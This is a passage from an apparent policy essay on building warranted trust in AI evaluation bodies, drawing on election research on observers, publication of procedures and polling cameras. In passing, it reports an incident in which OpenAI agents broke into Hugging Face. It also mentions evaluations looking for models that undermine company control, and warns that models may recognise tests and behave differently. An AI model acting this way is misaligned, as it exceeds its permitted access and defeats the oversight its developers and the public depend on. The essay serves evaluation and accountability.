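Differences in the audience's party or initial distrust are a weaker explanation. Republicans gained no less than Democrats from the official videos, and the most sceptical Republicans gained the most from the paid course. But people who join survey panels may be more open to persuasion than others. Stagnaro and colleagues turned away volunteers who did not want a long study, and they acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually receptive. Audience could also help explain why the California mailings did better than the Houston campaign. The mailings often worked best on voters with no party preference, while the Houston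 campaign targeted conservatives. People may also read a letter about their own ballot more carefully than a display advertisement.

It is hard to separate the effect of how much information people were given from the effect of how much they noticed. The Houston campaign sent out far more messages than any single-video study, but nobody knows how many each voter noticed. Participants certainly took in a lot from the 24 modules, because they had to answer each module's questions correctly before moving on. They also received $8.85 on average. An evaluation body could hardly pay the whole public to study its methods, though it might pay a few dozen citizens.

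Delay probably explains less than the one-week result suggests. The Houston campaign was still sending out messages during the survey, so fading effects could account for the failure only if most voters had last noticed a message several days earlier, which would also be a problem of attention. The effects of some explanations also last longer than a week. About a third of the gain from the paid course remained after two weeks, even though the researchers counted everyone who did not return as having lost all of it. Cao and Athey report that their effect lasted for a month. Both studies offered money for correct answers, and people may remember better what they have had to work out. But payment may not be essential. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports an experiment with 4,293 registered voters in which short texts answering election rumours in advance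 reduced belief in them for at least a week.

The questions also differed. The 0.27-point gain was for one county that most respondents had probably thought little about, and it did not extend to elections in general. In Houston, the researchers asked about general confidence and illegal voting by non-citizens, topics conservative Texans had heard a great deal about during the campaign. The one possible gain there concerned a particular procedure, voting by mail. This fits the surveys, in which information about a place or process mainly affects trust in it.

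Lack of attention is the most likely main reason for the Houston failure, and the broad questions and the audience's fixed opinions probably contributed. A decisive test would send the same messages to similar voters and vary how many of them watch. Until someone runs that test, an AI evaluation body should not expect an explanatory video to have the same effect outside a survey as it had in one.

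### Whether the added trust is warranted

An office that ignored its own safeguards could make the same video as one that followed them. None of these experiments checked whether viewers could tell the difference. In the Bayes example, nearly all unsound offices would "pass", so watching the video should hardly change how much a careful viewer trusts the office.

Two results suggest that many viewers are less careful than this. Virginia's video appealed to emotion and American identity and contained little about procedures, yet it raised trust about as much as Maricopa County's factual one. The evidence that the factual video did more to reduce belief in fraud was weak. Jennifer Gaudette described the second result in an interview, *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede?* (Grossmann, 2026). She had filmed herself in her car listing a few election safeguards, without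 saying that she was a researcher. Her video raised trust as much as a comic one made for Dane County, Wisconsin, and slightly less than a plain one from Maricopa County. Viewers remembered the details from the car video best but were the least interested in learning more from its source. Matt Grossmann, the interviewer, pointed out that if any self-recorded, unsourced video can persuade people, false ones can too.

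Other results are more encouraging. One of the least effective videos Gaudette's team tested showed a former and the current Colorado secretary of state, one a Republican and one a Democrat, agreeing that elections were secure without explaining why, so viewers seem to want reasons. Participants in the paid course who learned more facts also gained more confidence, although the researchers did not assign how much each person learned. The American safeguards in the videos do exist, so trust became more accurate among viewers who had underestimated them. It did not become fully warranted, because nothing in the experiments shows that it would fall if an office stopped following its procedures.

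A published procedure can be good evidence because someone might catch the institution breaking it. A party's technician with access to the machines could disprove "No counting machine is connected to the internet" in an afternoon, whereas "Our elections are secure" is too vague for anyone to refute. The citizen in the earlier example thinks it 70% likely that a body is sound. If 95% of sound bodies and 90% of unsound ones would publish a convincing procedure, seeing one raises the citizen's belief only to 71%. If outsiders also compare the body's conduct with its procedure, and expose half of the unsound ones without wrongly accusing any sound ones, only 45% of unsound bodies would still look convincing. The citizen's belief would then rise to 0.665 ÷ (0.665 + 0.135), or 83%. The extra 12 points come from the checking, since the procedure could be the same in both cases.

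Posting procedures serves a purpose even if almost nobody reads them, because a few specialists, journalists and opponents need the exact text to show that an institution has departed from it. What they checked and found can then be explained to a wider public.

Reassuring voters may also make some of them less likely to vote. In Cao and Athey's experiment, turnout was about 1.4 percentage points lower among people who had read that both parties oversee elections. The fall was concentrated among Republicans, especially moderate ones. Cao and Athey suggest that these voters may have felt less threatened by the other side and more confident of winning, and so saw less need to vote. Other studies did not find this fall. The California mailings raised turnout with some consistency, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. For *Can Addressing Integrity Concerns about Mail Balloting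 Increase Turnout?* (2022), Biggers, Elder and colleagues sent California voters information about ballot protections in 2020. Stagnaro and colleagues report that it had no measurable effect on turnout. If reassurance can make people less active, an AI evaluation body that reassures the public might also reduce the pressure on politicians to keep checking it.

### What an AI evaluation body should publish before a test

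The timing of publication matters more for an AI evaluation body than for an election office. Election rules are usually fixed before anyone votes, but an evaluator can often choose its method after seeing how the model behaves. Publishing the plan before testing lets outsiders see whether the evaluator changed it to suit a result.

| Item | What to publish before the test | What outsiders can check afterwards |
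|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model version, the dangers to be tested, the time available, and whether the company's safeguards are switched on | Whether the report omits a planned test, and whether the company released the version tested |
| Thresholds | The result that would count as a concern, the scoring rule and the number of attempts | Whether the verdict follows from the results |
| Who decides | The people who approve the findings, and anyone who can delay or overrule them | Whether someone else intervened |
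| Conflicts of interest | Funding, the access agreement, staff shareholdings and recent employers | Whether the evaluator left out a relevant tie |
| Withheld material | The kinds of information to be removed, the reason for each, and who reviews the removals | Whether the redactions fit the stated reasons |
| Expected date | When the report is due and how the body will announce a delay | Whether an unwelcome report has disappeared |

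The number of attempts a model gets at each task can determine whether it is judged dangerous. Suppose a body will call a model dangerous if it completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of completing each task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, it will complete about 30% of them and fall below the threshold. With five independent attempts, its chance of completing a given task at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so it will almost certainly exceed the threshold. Both rules are defensible, since a real attacker may or may not be able to try many times. But an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the conclusion it prefers.

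The expected date guards against a different kind of selection. If a body tests ten models and publishes only the six reports that the companies like, readers who never knew about the other four will think the industry is safer than it is. A public list of planned tests would show that four reports are missing.

Evaluators will sometimes have good reasons to depart from the plan. For example, a model may behave unexpectedly, or the company may provide access late. A plan that could never change would discourage testers from following up the most worrying behaviour. When the plan does change, the body should publish the change with its date and the reason, and leave the original plan online.

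Announcing a test can also reveal that a company is about to release a model. An oversight body could avoid this by publishing its standing procedure and giving the dated plan for each test to an outside organisation, which would publish the plan when the model comes out. If the company cancels the release, the organisation should still publish the plan after a fixed time, because otherwise bad results from cancelled models would be easy to hide.

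Some material has to stay secret, above all the test questions and any answers that would help someone build a weapon. Publishing detailed descriptions of test scenarios is risky too, since a model trained on them may recognise the test and behave differently. An oversight body should also withhold the laboratory's security arrangements and any ways around a model's safeguards that the company has not yet fixed. It can usually leave out trade secrets as well, unless readers need them to understand the verdict. The body can publish most of this material later, such as test questions once it has retired them and flaws once the company has fixed them, so every category of secret material should have a review date.

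An oversight body can commit publicly to its test questions in advance while keeping them secret. Before the test, it runs the file of questions and scoring rules through a standard formula that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and publishes the hash. An auditor who later sees the file can run the same formula, and if anyone has changed even one word, the result will be different. A matching hash shows that the questions are the original ones, but an expert still has to read them to judge whether they were any good.

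### The unpublished American framework

As of November, the US government had not released its framework for testing advanced AI models, so for all six items in the table, outsiders had no official text to check the government's conduct against.

Suppose the government asks one company to delay a model and lets a competitor release a similar one. The first model may have failed a test that the second passed, or the second company may have better political connections. If the government publishes no threshold and names no decision-maker, the public cannot tell which explanation is true. This also harms honest officials, because they cannot show that they followed an unpublished rule.

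Security could justify withholding part of the framework, such as the exact tests and cut-off scores, because these could help someone get a dangerous model through review. It does not justify withholding who makes the decision, how long a review may take, whether a company can appeal, or what ties the reviewers have to the industry. The government could release a version with the sensitive parts removed and a reason given for each removal. NIST's public consultation on measuring uplift shows that the government can discuss some methods openly.

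Publishing the framework would probably not raise public confidence much by itself. A month of advertising hardly affected sceptical voters in Houston, and a long government document is unlikely to do better. A stronger reason to publish is that legislators, campaign groups and rival companies could use the text to catch unequal treatment. If the framework turned out to be weak, publishing it might even lower trust at first, and that fall would be warranted.

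### Writing for experts and for the public

Experts and the public need separate documents. The expert version should be complete enough for another team to repeat the test or explain why it cannot. It should define every measure, state which model version and software tools the testers used, and record all changes since the previous version. It can be long, because its readers will search for the part they need.

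A longer public version can build less trust. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections*, a set of research summaries, reports that a concise video about a few core protections raised trust more than one that covered the same protections and then added a long list of others. Local detail can also reduce trust. Sherlock, Grainger and colleagues found that a general explanation of American mail voting raised trust in government by six percentage points, while an explanation of state-specific processes lowered trust in local government during elections. One possible reason is that readers who see more steps can imagine more things going wrong. An AI evaluation body should still include the awkward steps in the full document and link to it clearly from the short one.

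Boudreau, Kousser and Uribe, in *Should public information campaigns use videos or posters to increase trust*, found that short videos worked better than posters. The Maricopa experiment found no difference between a television interview and a studio advertisement with the same words, so a small evaluation body can offer its staff for interviews instead of buying airtime. Expensive production also seems unnecessary. Gaudette described the videos that work as boring and cheap, and thought their dullness might make viewers less likely to suspect a hidden motive.

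A public explanation should give reasons rather than assurances, and it does not need to start by warning people about misinformation. Scientific American described a 2025 experiment on election claims in which belief in false statements was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% among people who first received a warning, and 10.6% among people who received only a simple explanation.

The best facts to choose answer a suspicion people already have. For elections, Gaudette singled out the facts that the machines are not connected to the internet and that both parties watch the count. Nobody has yet established the equivalent facts for AI evaluation, but people are likely to suspect that the company pays for the test, chooses the questions or can hide the result. A short public notice might read as follows, with each sentence making a claim that someone could later disprove: "The company did not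 choose our questions. It may ask us to remove trade secrets, but not our conclusions. Two outside specialists will see everything we remove and can object in public."

The notice also has to include unflattering facts. Gaudette advises election officials to admit that a few illegal votes occur and to explain how they were caught, because anyone can find those cases with a simple search. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill should likewise say so at the top of its public summary, even if some readers then trust it less.

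## Admitting outside observers

Outsiders can catch an institution breaking its published procedures only if it lets them in. The institution has to decide whom to admit, what to show them and what they may say afterwards. Governments have made these decisions about election observers for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Anthropic and OpenAI published their terms for embedded assessors only this autumn.

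### Whom to admit

*Who's There?* (Bush and Prather, 2018) describes two ways observers could raise confidence in an election. Inviting them makes a government look less likely to cheat, and their presence makes cheating harder. Both effects depend on voters thinking that the observers could find fraud and would report it. A government that plans to cheat has little to fear from observers who are incompetent or on its side, so inviting them is weak evidence that the election will be fair.

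Bush and Prather tested this in Tunisia just after the presidential election of December 2014. Observers from the United States, the European Union, the Arab League, the African Union and Tunisia itself had been present. Interviewers questioned 1,107 people face to face and rolled dice to decide what each would hear. Some heard nothing about observers, and the rest heard that observers from one of these five had monitored the campaign, the voting and the count.

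On average, this information made no difference. Confidence rose only among people told about the Arab League's observers. In the group that heard nothing, 75% of people trusted the results and thought they reflected the will of the people. Hearing about the Arab League's observers would raise that share to about 83%, by a rough conversion from the study's statistical model. This evidence is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The gain came from people who had not supported the winner. His supporters were already almost certain that the election was sound.

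Tunisians thought Arab League observers more capable of detecting fraud than American, African Union or Tunisian ones, and less likely than the Americans to favour a party. This is surprising, because specialists have criticised the League's missions as improvised and ineffective. Bush and Prather suggest that the League looked capable because of the shared language and the wealth of the Gulf states, and neutral because its members had backed different sides in the region's politics. But people rated the observers after saying whether they trusted the election, so some may have thought well of the observers because they already trusted the result.

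The observers who reassured people most were among the least rigorous, so the trust they inspired may not have been warranted. An AI evaluation body that chose observers only for their popularity could have the same problem. It should first choose observers who can find its faults, and then explain to the public what they do.

Explaining what observers do may itself increase public confidence. In *Building Confidence in Elections*, Brancati (2014) gave people in Kosovo different amounts of information about election monitors' duties around the 2009 and 2010 municipal elections. Those who knew more thought the elections were freer and fairer, and partly credited the monitors, but were no more likely to vote.

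Partisan observers can be useful too. In many countries the parties send their own agents to watch the count, and everyone present signs the tally sheet. In *When Do Voters See Fraud?*, Mbozi (2024) tested how much each signature matters with a conjoint experiment, in which people compare options whose features vary at random. Online, 140 Malawians and 250 Kenyans each saw three pairs of simplified tally sheets and, in each pair, chose the one they considered more reliable. Some sheets had the signature of the presiding officer, a neutral observer or agents from one or both main parties, and some had crossed-out vote totals.

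Each signature raised the chance that people chose a sheet by 10 to 20 percentage points. Signatures from both parties' agents together raised it by 34 points, compared with a sheet that no agent had signed. People valued the other party's agent as well as their own. Who signed mattered as well as how many, since a sheet signed only by both parties' agents caused about as little concern as one signed by three people, an official, a single agent and a neutral observer.

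Mbozi's respondents were more educated than most people in either country, and the survey had told them that a signature was a useful sign that someone took part in the count. Few real voters ever look at a tally sheet, so the experiment shows what people find convincing when they have the evidence in front of them, but not whether they would ever see it. Still, it is the best support so far for having groups with opposed interests watch the same AI test and sign the same record.

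### What observers should see

Observers can also change what an institution does, whatever the public thinks of them. *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde, 2007) measures this effect in Armenia's 2003 presidential election. International observers visited some polling stations and not others in a pattern that was close to random, so the election approximated a randomized experiment. The incumbent's vote share was on average 5.8 percentage points lower at the stations that observers visited in the first round. They visited 42% of stations, so the effect on the national result was about 2.4 points (0.42 × 5.8).

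Hyde concluded that the observers reduced election-day fraud at the stations they visited, though they may not have eliminated it. If the observers sought out suspicious stations, the true effect would be larger than the measured one. The true effect would be smaller if people committing fraud moved their extra ballots to unobserved stations, because that would widen the gap between observed and unobserved stations without reducing fraud overall.

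Misconduct could also move elsewhere in AI evaluation, since a testing team that knows which tests an observer will attend can be careful with those and cut corners on the rest. Random visits make this harder. Suppose each test has a one-in-five chance of being observed, decided on the day. If a team cuts corners on ten tests, the chance that an observer attends none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An observer who is present must still recognise when the team is cutting corners, which is harder in a laboratory than at a polling station.

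When observers arrive also matters. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Testers who see only the model also learn nothing about the company's safeguards, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo's example is an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before a final test could have caught it. Apollo sells evaluations and had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about timing is sound.

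Some election offices show the process to anyone who asks. In Arizona, Maricopa County ran tours of about two hours through its command centre, ballot vault, counting room and warehouse. Prather and Kousser, in *Can election facility tours increase trust in elections?*, surveyed visitors at the start and end of the tour. The 201 visitors who rated their trust in the county's elections rose from an average of 3.57 to 3.82 on a four-point scale. The 57 Republicans rose from 3.09 to 3.53, while the 91 Democrats started at 3.95 and had little room to rise. Visitors' trust in American elections as a whole rose by 0.15 points.

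These figures probably overstate the tours' effect. The visitors chose to come, and the Republicans among them arrived with an average trust of about 3 out of 4, much higher than a typical election denier's. There was no control group. Visitors took the second survey right after two hours with friendly officials, and Prather and Kousser don't know how long the gains lasted. The survey was also optional. Richer reports in *Can Election Facility Tours Improve Voter Confidence?* that by the end of 2024, 329 of more than 1,000 visitors had completed it, and their average score rose from 3.63 to 3.86. If the tour had no effect on the others, the average gain among all visitors was less than 0.08 points.

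Even taken at face value, the gain in trust in the county's elections was no larger than the 0.27 points that a filmed interview about vote counting produced in the Maricopa experiment, which did have a control group. Unlike the interview, the tours were also followed by higher trust in elections outside the county. Many visitors wrote that they appreciated being able to talk to the officials, which may have mattered as much as anything they saw.

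Richer's office let visitors try checking signatures themselves, which was better than offering a tour. A tour of an AI laboratory would be a weak check because an unsound body could offer the same one. An AI evaluation body could instead ask visitors to score a few harmless answers from an old test and compare their scores with the official ones. Visitors would learn how scoring works and how much judgement it takes. To find out whether a particular test was fair, they would need to see its records.

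### What observers may say

Election observers' reports usually mix praise and criticism. Observer missions praised Tunisia's October 2014 parliamentary election overall but noted breaches of campaign finance rules and rumours of vote buying. Bush and Prather (2017), in *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility*, used these mixed verdicts to test how praise and criticism affect the public. Interviewers read positive findings to 353 people and negative findings to 409, while 218 heard nothing about observers (Agnihotri, *Election Observers and Perceptions of Electoral Credibility*).

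Confidence was about 3.2 on a four-point scale among people who had heard the praise and 3.1 among those who had heard the criticism. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had heard nothing. For comparison, voters for the winning party were about 0.5 points more confident than everyone else. Whether the observers were American or Tunisian made no difference.

Voters for Ennahda, the main losing party, reacted more strongly than average to criticism, which lowered their confidence by 0.38 points. Praise had no measurable effect on them. They may have been unsure about the election and learned something from the criticism, or they may have welcomed an excuse for losing, but the experiment can't show which.

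Among people who are already disappointed, an institution may therefore gain little from a good report and lose a lot from a bad one, so it has a reason to want control over what observers publish. The experiment also shows how much influence the writer of a summary has, because both groups heard true statements from the same set of reports. An observer of AI tests should write the public summary of its own findings, and the company should not be able to publish a more favorable one first.

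### Friendly observers and rival verdicts

Governments that expect criticism of an election have found it easier to invite additional observers who will approve of it than to censor critics. Researchers call these groups "zombie" monitors. They copy the form of a professional mission without its independence or methods. According to *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026), zombie monitors were watching about as many elections as high-quality monitors were by 2020.

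*Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) reports that Azerbaijan had more than 20 observer groups at its 2013 election, which some analysts saw as an attempt to dilute the main European mission's criticism. It also describes Cambodia's 2018 election, where the government had stopped the main opposition party from competing and the United Nations and the European Union refused to send observers. The government invited parliamentarians from right-wing populist parties in Europe, one of whom said of the opposition, "I know nothing about it". It then presented their praise as the approval of "EU observers".

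Morrison and colleagues then counted protests, clashes and similar events in the month after each of 328 elections with international observers, held between 1990 and 2012 in a sample of 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. Their model compares elections that are alike in quality, earlier unrest and several other respects. It predicts about 12 such events when two observer groups both condemned the election, and about two when one group condemned it and the other approved it.

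Governments choose whom to invite, so some unmeasured difference between these elections could explain part of the gap. For example, a government able to attract friendly observers may also be better at preventing protests. But Morrison and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in Turkey. People who saw conflicting verdicts thought better of the election and supported protest less than people who saw only criticism. Fewer clashes may save lives, but if the election was fraudulent, people are calmer because they have a false impression of it.

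The Bayes example shows why a second opinion can mislead. Suppose a strict observer, who passes only 20% of unsound bodies, condemns a body, and a citizen's belief that it is sound falls from 70% to 13%. Then a friendly observer, who passes 90% of unsound bodies, approves it. The citizen's belief should stay at about 13% if they know how lenient this observer is, but it will rise to 41% if they mistake the observer for a strict one and assume that the two observers make mistakes independently.

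Voters often can't tell credible observers from unreliable ones, but a critical report can still lower their confidence in an election. Özkaraca and Pratt asked about 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. A critical report from the African Union or the European Union lowered ratings of the election by about two points on an eleven-point scale, from an average of 5.1. In some versions, the president then attacked the observers as ignorant and biased. In others, the government pointed to a favourable report from the East African Community, a regional organisation whose observation missions have a poor record. Neither response restored confidence on average, and the attack made people slightly more willing to protest.

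The average again combines opposite effects, because both responses persuaded the president's strong supporters and made his opponents more suspicious. It is not clear why a rival verdict worked in Turkey and failed in Kenya. The Kenyans may have discounted the favourable report, with good reason, because they heard about it from a government that was defending itself.

Özkaraca and Pratt also put about 200 current and former American foreign policy officials through a simulated White House meeting on the same election. With this group, both responses worked at least partly. Officials who heard them thought better of the election than those who heard only the criticism, and citing the friendly monitor avoided a backlash in their recommendations on aid to Kenya. This result may be more relevant to AI than the one for citizens, because many officials and journalists who read evaluation reports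 know as little about model testing as American diplomats know about vote counting in Kenya.

An AI company that disliked one evaluator's findings could hire a more lenient evaluator and announce that independent experts disagree. If every evaluator published a list of its past assessments and their verdicts, readers could see which evaluators have never found a serious fault. This would be a better defence than banning second opinions, since the first evaluator may be wrong. When two evaluators disagree about a model, they should also say whether they ran different tests, saw different evidence or drew different conclusions from the same results.

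### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and pointed to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The arrangements that followed are quite different.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. It would show the material to evaluators, who would share evidence and conclusions with the public. This is close to what O'Neill meant by intelligent accountability. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have nearly the same access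 to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, in which its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

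| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo Research can explain the limits on its work |
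| Publication and delay | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Money and conflicts | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially | Rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods |

Anthropic's terms on access are clearly better. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the OpenAI pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he praised the choice of assessors and thought the pilot might well satisfy OpenAI's separate promises under the White House accord. However, OpenAI's plan has the advantage of using four organisations with different specialities, which are less likely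 to miss the same thing and would be harder for a company to pressure all at once.

The right to redact can undo much of the benefit of this access. News reports on the October announcement, such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), said Anthropic could remove certain sensitive findings. The terms for the first major report were broader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor sees. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

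Readers know this because METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its power and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it could share its main conclusions freely. Readers still have to take METR's word for what the hidden evidence shows, but they know they are doing so. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", at OpenAI. This may be the most valuable clause in either arrangement for public trust, because without it a heavily censored report can look the same as a complete one.

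A company can have good reasons to delay a report, such as fixing a security flaw before attackers read about it. But delay can make the report useless if the company releases the model in the meantime. An evaluation body could reduce this risk by agreeing on a maximum delay in advance. It should also be free to immediately publish any findings that bear on a release decision, leaving out only the details of any security flaw.

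Financial dependence raises a similar problem. Anthropic's rule against it is sensible, but an evaluator can depend on a company that pays it nothing, because its reputation and research may rest on access that only the company can grant. METR's presence at both companies may help, since it could continue its work if it lost access to one. An assessor's published list of conflicts should therefore state what share of its income comes from AI companies and whether the company being assessed can cut off payments or access because it dislikes a finding.

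### Critics as well as specialists

Before the October terms came out, SE Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered the question with a flat no. Gyges argued that METR is too small and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has, whereas a bank supervisor has the law behind it. Gyges also quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had dated or lived with someone at the firm under audit would normally have to step aside.

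The October terms address part of this. METR now has more access than Gyges could have known about, and it has publicly disclosed redactions that reflect poorly on the arrangement. But Anthropic still grants the access voluntarily, and the social ties remain. These are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people able to judge an advanced model have often worked or studied with those who built it. The Tunisian experiment suggests that such ties will reduce public confidence in METR even if they never affect its judgement, because observers have to seem unbiased as well as capable.

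Replacing specialists with critics would create the opposite problem. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. A campaigner with access to the laboratory but no technical training would probably miss a badly designed test. It makes more sense to have both work together, so that the specialist can explain what a result means and the critic can ask why nobody ran a different test.

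An institution under observation should not choose its own critics, because it would be tempted to pick the mildest. An AI evaluation body could reserve one place for each of two opposed camps and let each camp name its own observer. The body could refuse a nominee only for a security risk or a financial conflict, and would have to publish the reason. Both observers would follow the same secrecy rules as the specialists. Each could add a signed statement of about a page to the final report, saying what they had watched and where they disagreed. The two signatures would serve the same purpose as the rival signatures on Mbozi's tally sheets.

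Admitting critics is risky because one of them might leak dangerous material or present an ordinary mistake as proof of corruption. The body can reduce the first risk by showing the most hazardous test answers only to a few vetted specialists and disclosing that restriction. It should accept some of the second risk, because a critic who could never embarrass it would not convince anybody.

Institutions also have reason to invite people with no formal role. At a forum covered by Votebeat (2025), one panellist pointed to pastors, precinct captains and politically active neighbours, who care about the details of elections and shape what others think. The equivalents for AI might include trade union officers, local journalists, science teachers and legislators' staff. They could not audit a test, but they could question the people who run it and share what they learned with those who already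 trust them.

### How to recognise a decorative observer

Some observers make an institution look open without being able to affect it. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluation may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. It proposed that evaluators should work by trying to verify or disprove specific safety claims, which gives the company a real chance of failing. The election evidence suggests further warning signs:

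- The institution chooses the observers, and none of them has ever published a serious criticism of anyone.
- The observers see only what their hosts have prepared for them, or know in advance which tests they will watch.
- They arrive when the important decisions are over, for example a few days before a release.
- They cannot say publicly what they asked to see and did not get.
- The institution can redact or delay a report without a time limit and without anyone outside reviewing its reasons.
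- It can end the arrangement at will, and need not explain why.
- Nobody has to reply to the findings, so a warning and a clean report have the same effect.

One of these signs alone proves little. A new evaluator has no record of criticism yet, and even a good one may have to accept access that the company can withdraw, because no law guarantees it. But when several signs appear together, readers should treat the observer's approval as close to worthless.

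METR's position at Anthropic shows few of these signs. Its access is wide and it can report that Anthropic has removed evidence, but the company decided how much to remove and could end the arrangement. OpenAI's assessors have less freedom to explore, and their pilots are short, but Apollo Research can say publicly where the limits were. Apollo's final report should be useful for its list of what assessors couldn't examine as well as for its findings.

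## Livestreams and recordings

Outside observers are few, and everyone else has to rely on their accounts. Livestreams and recordings let anyone check what happened, either live or later. The best evidence on the effects of cameras comes from Russia, where officials have often falsified election results and the government itself installed the cameras.

### Cameras in Russian and Azerbaijani polling stations

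For the 2018 presidential election, Russia's Central Election Commission suggested putting webcams in polling stations with more than 1,000 registered voters. *Illusive Transparency*, by the economist Anastasiia Faikina, uses a regression discontinuity design to measure the cameras' effect, comparing stations just above that cutoff with stations just below it. A station with 1,010 voters should be much like one with 990, so if the incumbent's vote drops suddenly at 1,000, the cameras are the most likely cause. Comparing all stations with cameras to all those without would be misleading, because large stations differ from small ones in many other ways.

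Faikina had results from 23,000 stations serving 25 million voters. She found no sign that officials had adjusted the voter lists to keep stations on one side of the cutoff, and no similar drop in earlier elections or at other station sizes.

Stations just above the cutoff recorded about 25 fewer votes for the incumbent, Vladimir Putin, than stations just below it. Officials had not followed the rule exactly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of having a camera by only about 60 percentage points. A camera therefore reduced Putin's count by about 42 votes (25 ÷ 0.6), or 8.3%. Reported turnout fell from 67.7% to 64.2%, while the other candidates' votes did not change significantly. This is what we would expect if the cameras stopped officials from stuffing ballot boxes. Putin's share of the vote fell by only about one percentage point because fake ballots had inflated both his count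 and the total.

Officials moved much of the fraud to neighbouring stations without cameras. Faikina found an increase there and roughly estimated that it offset more than half of the reduction at stations with cameras.

She then tested how news of the cameras affects public opinion. Two weeks before the 2019 local elections, she surveyed 1,097 people across Russia and told a random half that many polling stations would have video monitoring. The news made no significant difference to people who already knew about transparency measures, which she judged by whether they had heard of transparent ballot boxes. Among the rest, the share who fully trusted the results to be fair rose from 22.6% to 29.3%, and the share who intended to vote for the ruling party, United Russia, rose from 25.8% to 34.5%.

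Cameras did prevent some fraud, so a slightly better opinion of Russian elections might have been reasonable, but full trust was not. Respondents heard only that the cameras would be there, and had no way of knowing how many stations would lack them or what earlier footage had shown. The announcement would presumably have raised trust just as much if the cameras had stopped no fraud, so the added trust was unwarranted. This trust also rewards a government for installing cameras it knows how to evade.

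Russian Election Monitor's *No public video broadcast from the polling stations during the September elections* (2021) reports that independent observers saved the 2018 streams from more than 8,000 polling stations. In half of the stations they could review, officials had inflated turnout by more than 20%. Only 11% of stations had followed the counting procedures in full. The recordings therefore gave people good reason to lower the trust that news of the cameras had raised.

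The authorities gradually took this check away from the public. After the first broadcasts, in 2012, hundreds of clips of ballot stuffing and other fraud appeared online, and the commission stopped broadcasting for four years. It brought the streams back in 2016 but made recordings harder to get. In 2019 it added a test to block automatic downloads, and in 2021 it abolished the public site, so that only election commissions, parties and candidates had access. According to Russian Election Monitor, the recordings mattered more than the live streams, because watching thousands of polling stations in real time takes too many people.

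In Azerbaijan, the first country to put webcams in individual polling stations, fraud appears to have changed form. The political scientist Fredrik Sjoberg found lower turnout at stations with cameras, a sign of less ballot stuffing. He also checked the last digits of the reported vote totals. In an honest count, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about a tenth of the time, but people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. Among similar stations, only those with cameras departed significantly from the honest pattern. In the abstract of his working paper, published on the blog Election Updates, Sjoberg writes that officials fabricated counts out of the cameras' view and gained "a veneer of legitimacy".

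Sjoberg's evidence is weaker than Faikina's. He matched stations on size, district, past turnout and competitiveness, but the two groups could still have differed in other ways. Also, finding a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Still, both studies suggest that officials who want to cheat will find a place or a method that the camera misses.

RFE/RL reported on footage from Azerbaijan's 2018 election in which poll workers appeared to switch a ballot box while briefly blocking the webcam's view. According to bne IntelliNews' *Observers report Azerbaijan election marred with fraud*, observers again found fraud through the official cameras at a later election, and a television channel owned by the state oil company complained about the observers for doing so.

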